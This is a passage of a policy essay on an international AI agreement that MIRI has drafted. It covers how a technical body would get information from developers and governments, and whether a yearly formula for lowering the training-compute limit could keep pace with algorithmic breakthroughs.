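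A technical body can also give bad advice because developers and governments withhold information from it. The agreement would require developers to show the body their training code and data before any run above 10^22 FLOP, and to provide copies of the model on request. It would also protect whistleblowers and give the body a channel for receiving intelligence from governments. The body would therefore get far more information than the European Commission or California's Department of Technology can expect under present law. The most likely gaps are in military data centres, where inspectors might have less access, and in secret research. A government that found a much more efficient training method would have a strong reason to hide it, and the council would then not know that the limit was too high.

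The objection to a formula is that it could commit governments to a mistake. In explaining its thresholds, MIRI notes that forecasts of capability from compute assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are now improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt stopped that improvement, but there would then be little improvement left for a formula to correct for. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A formula that cut the limit to a third each year would have left it about seven times too high as soon as developers adopted the new design.

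This is a good argument against relying on a formula alone. Negotiators could combine a modest automatic reduction with the emergency clause in MIRI's drafts. The limit would fall every year unless the council agreed to stop it, so it would keep falling slowly during a deadlock, and the technical body could lower it faster after a breakthrough. Governments that hoped to loosen the limit later would probably resist this, because they would have to win a vote to keep it where it was.
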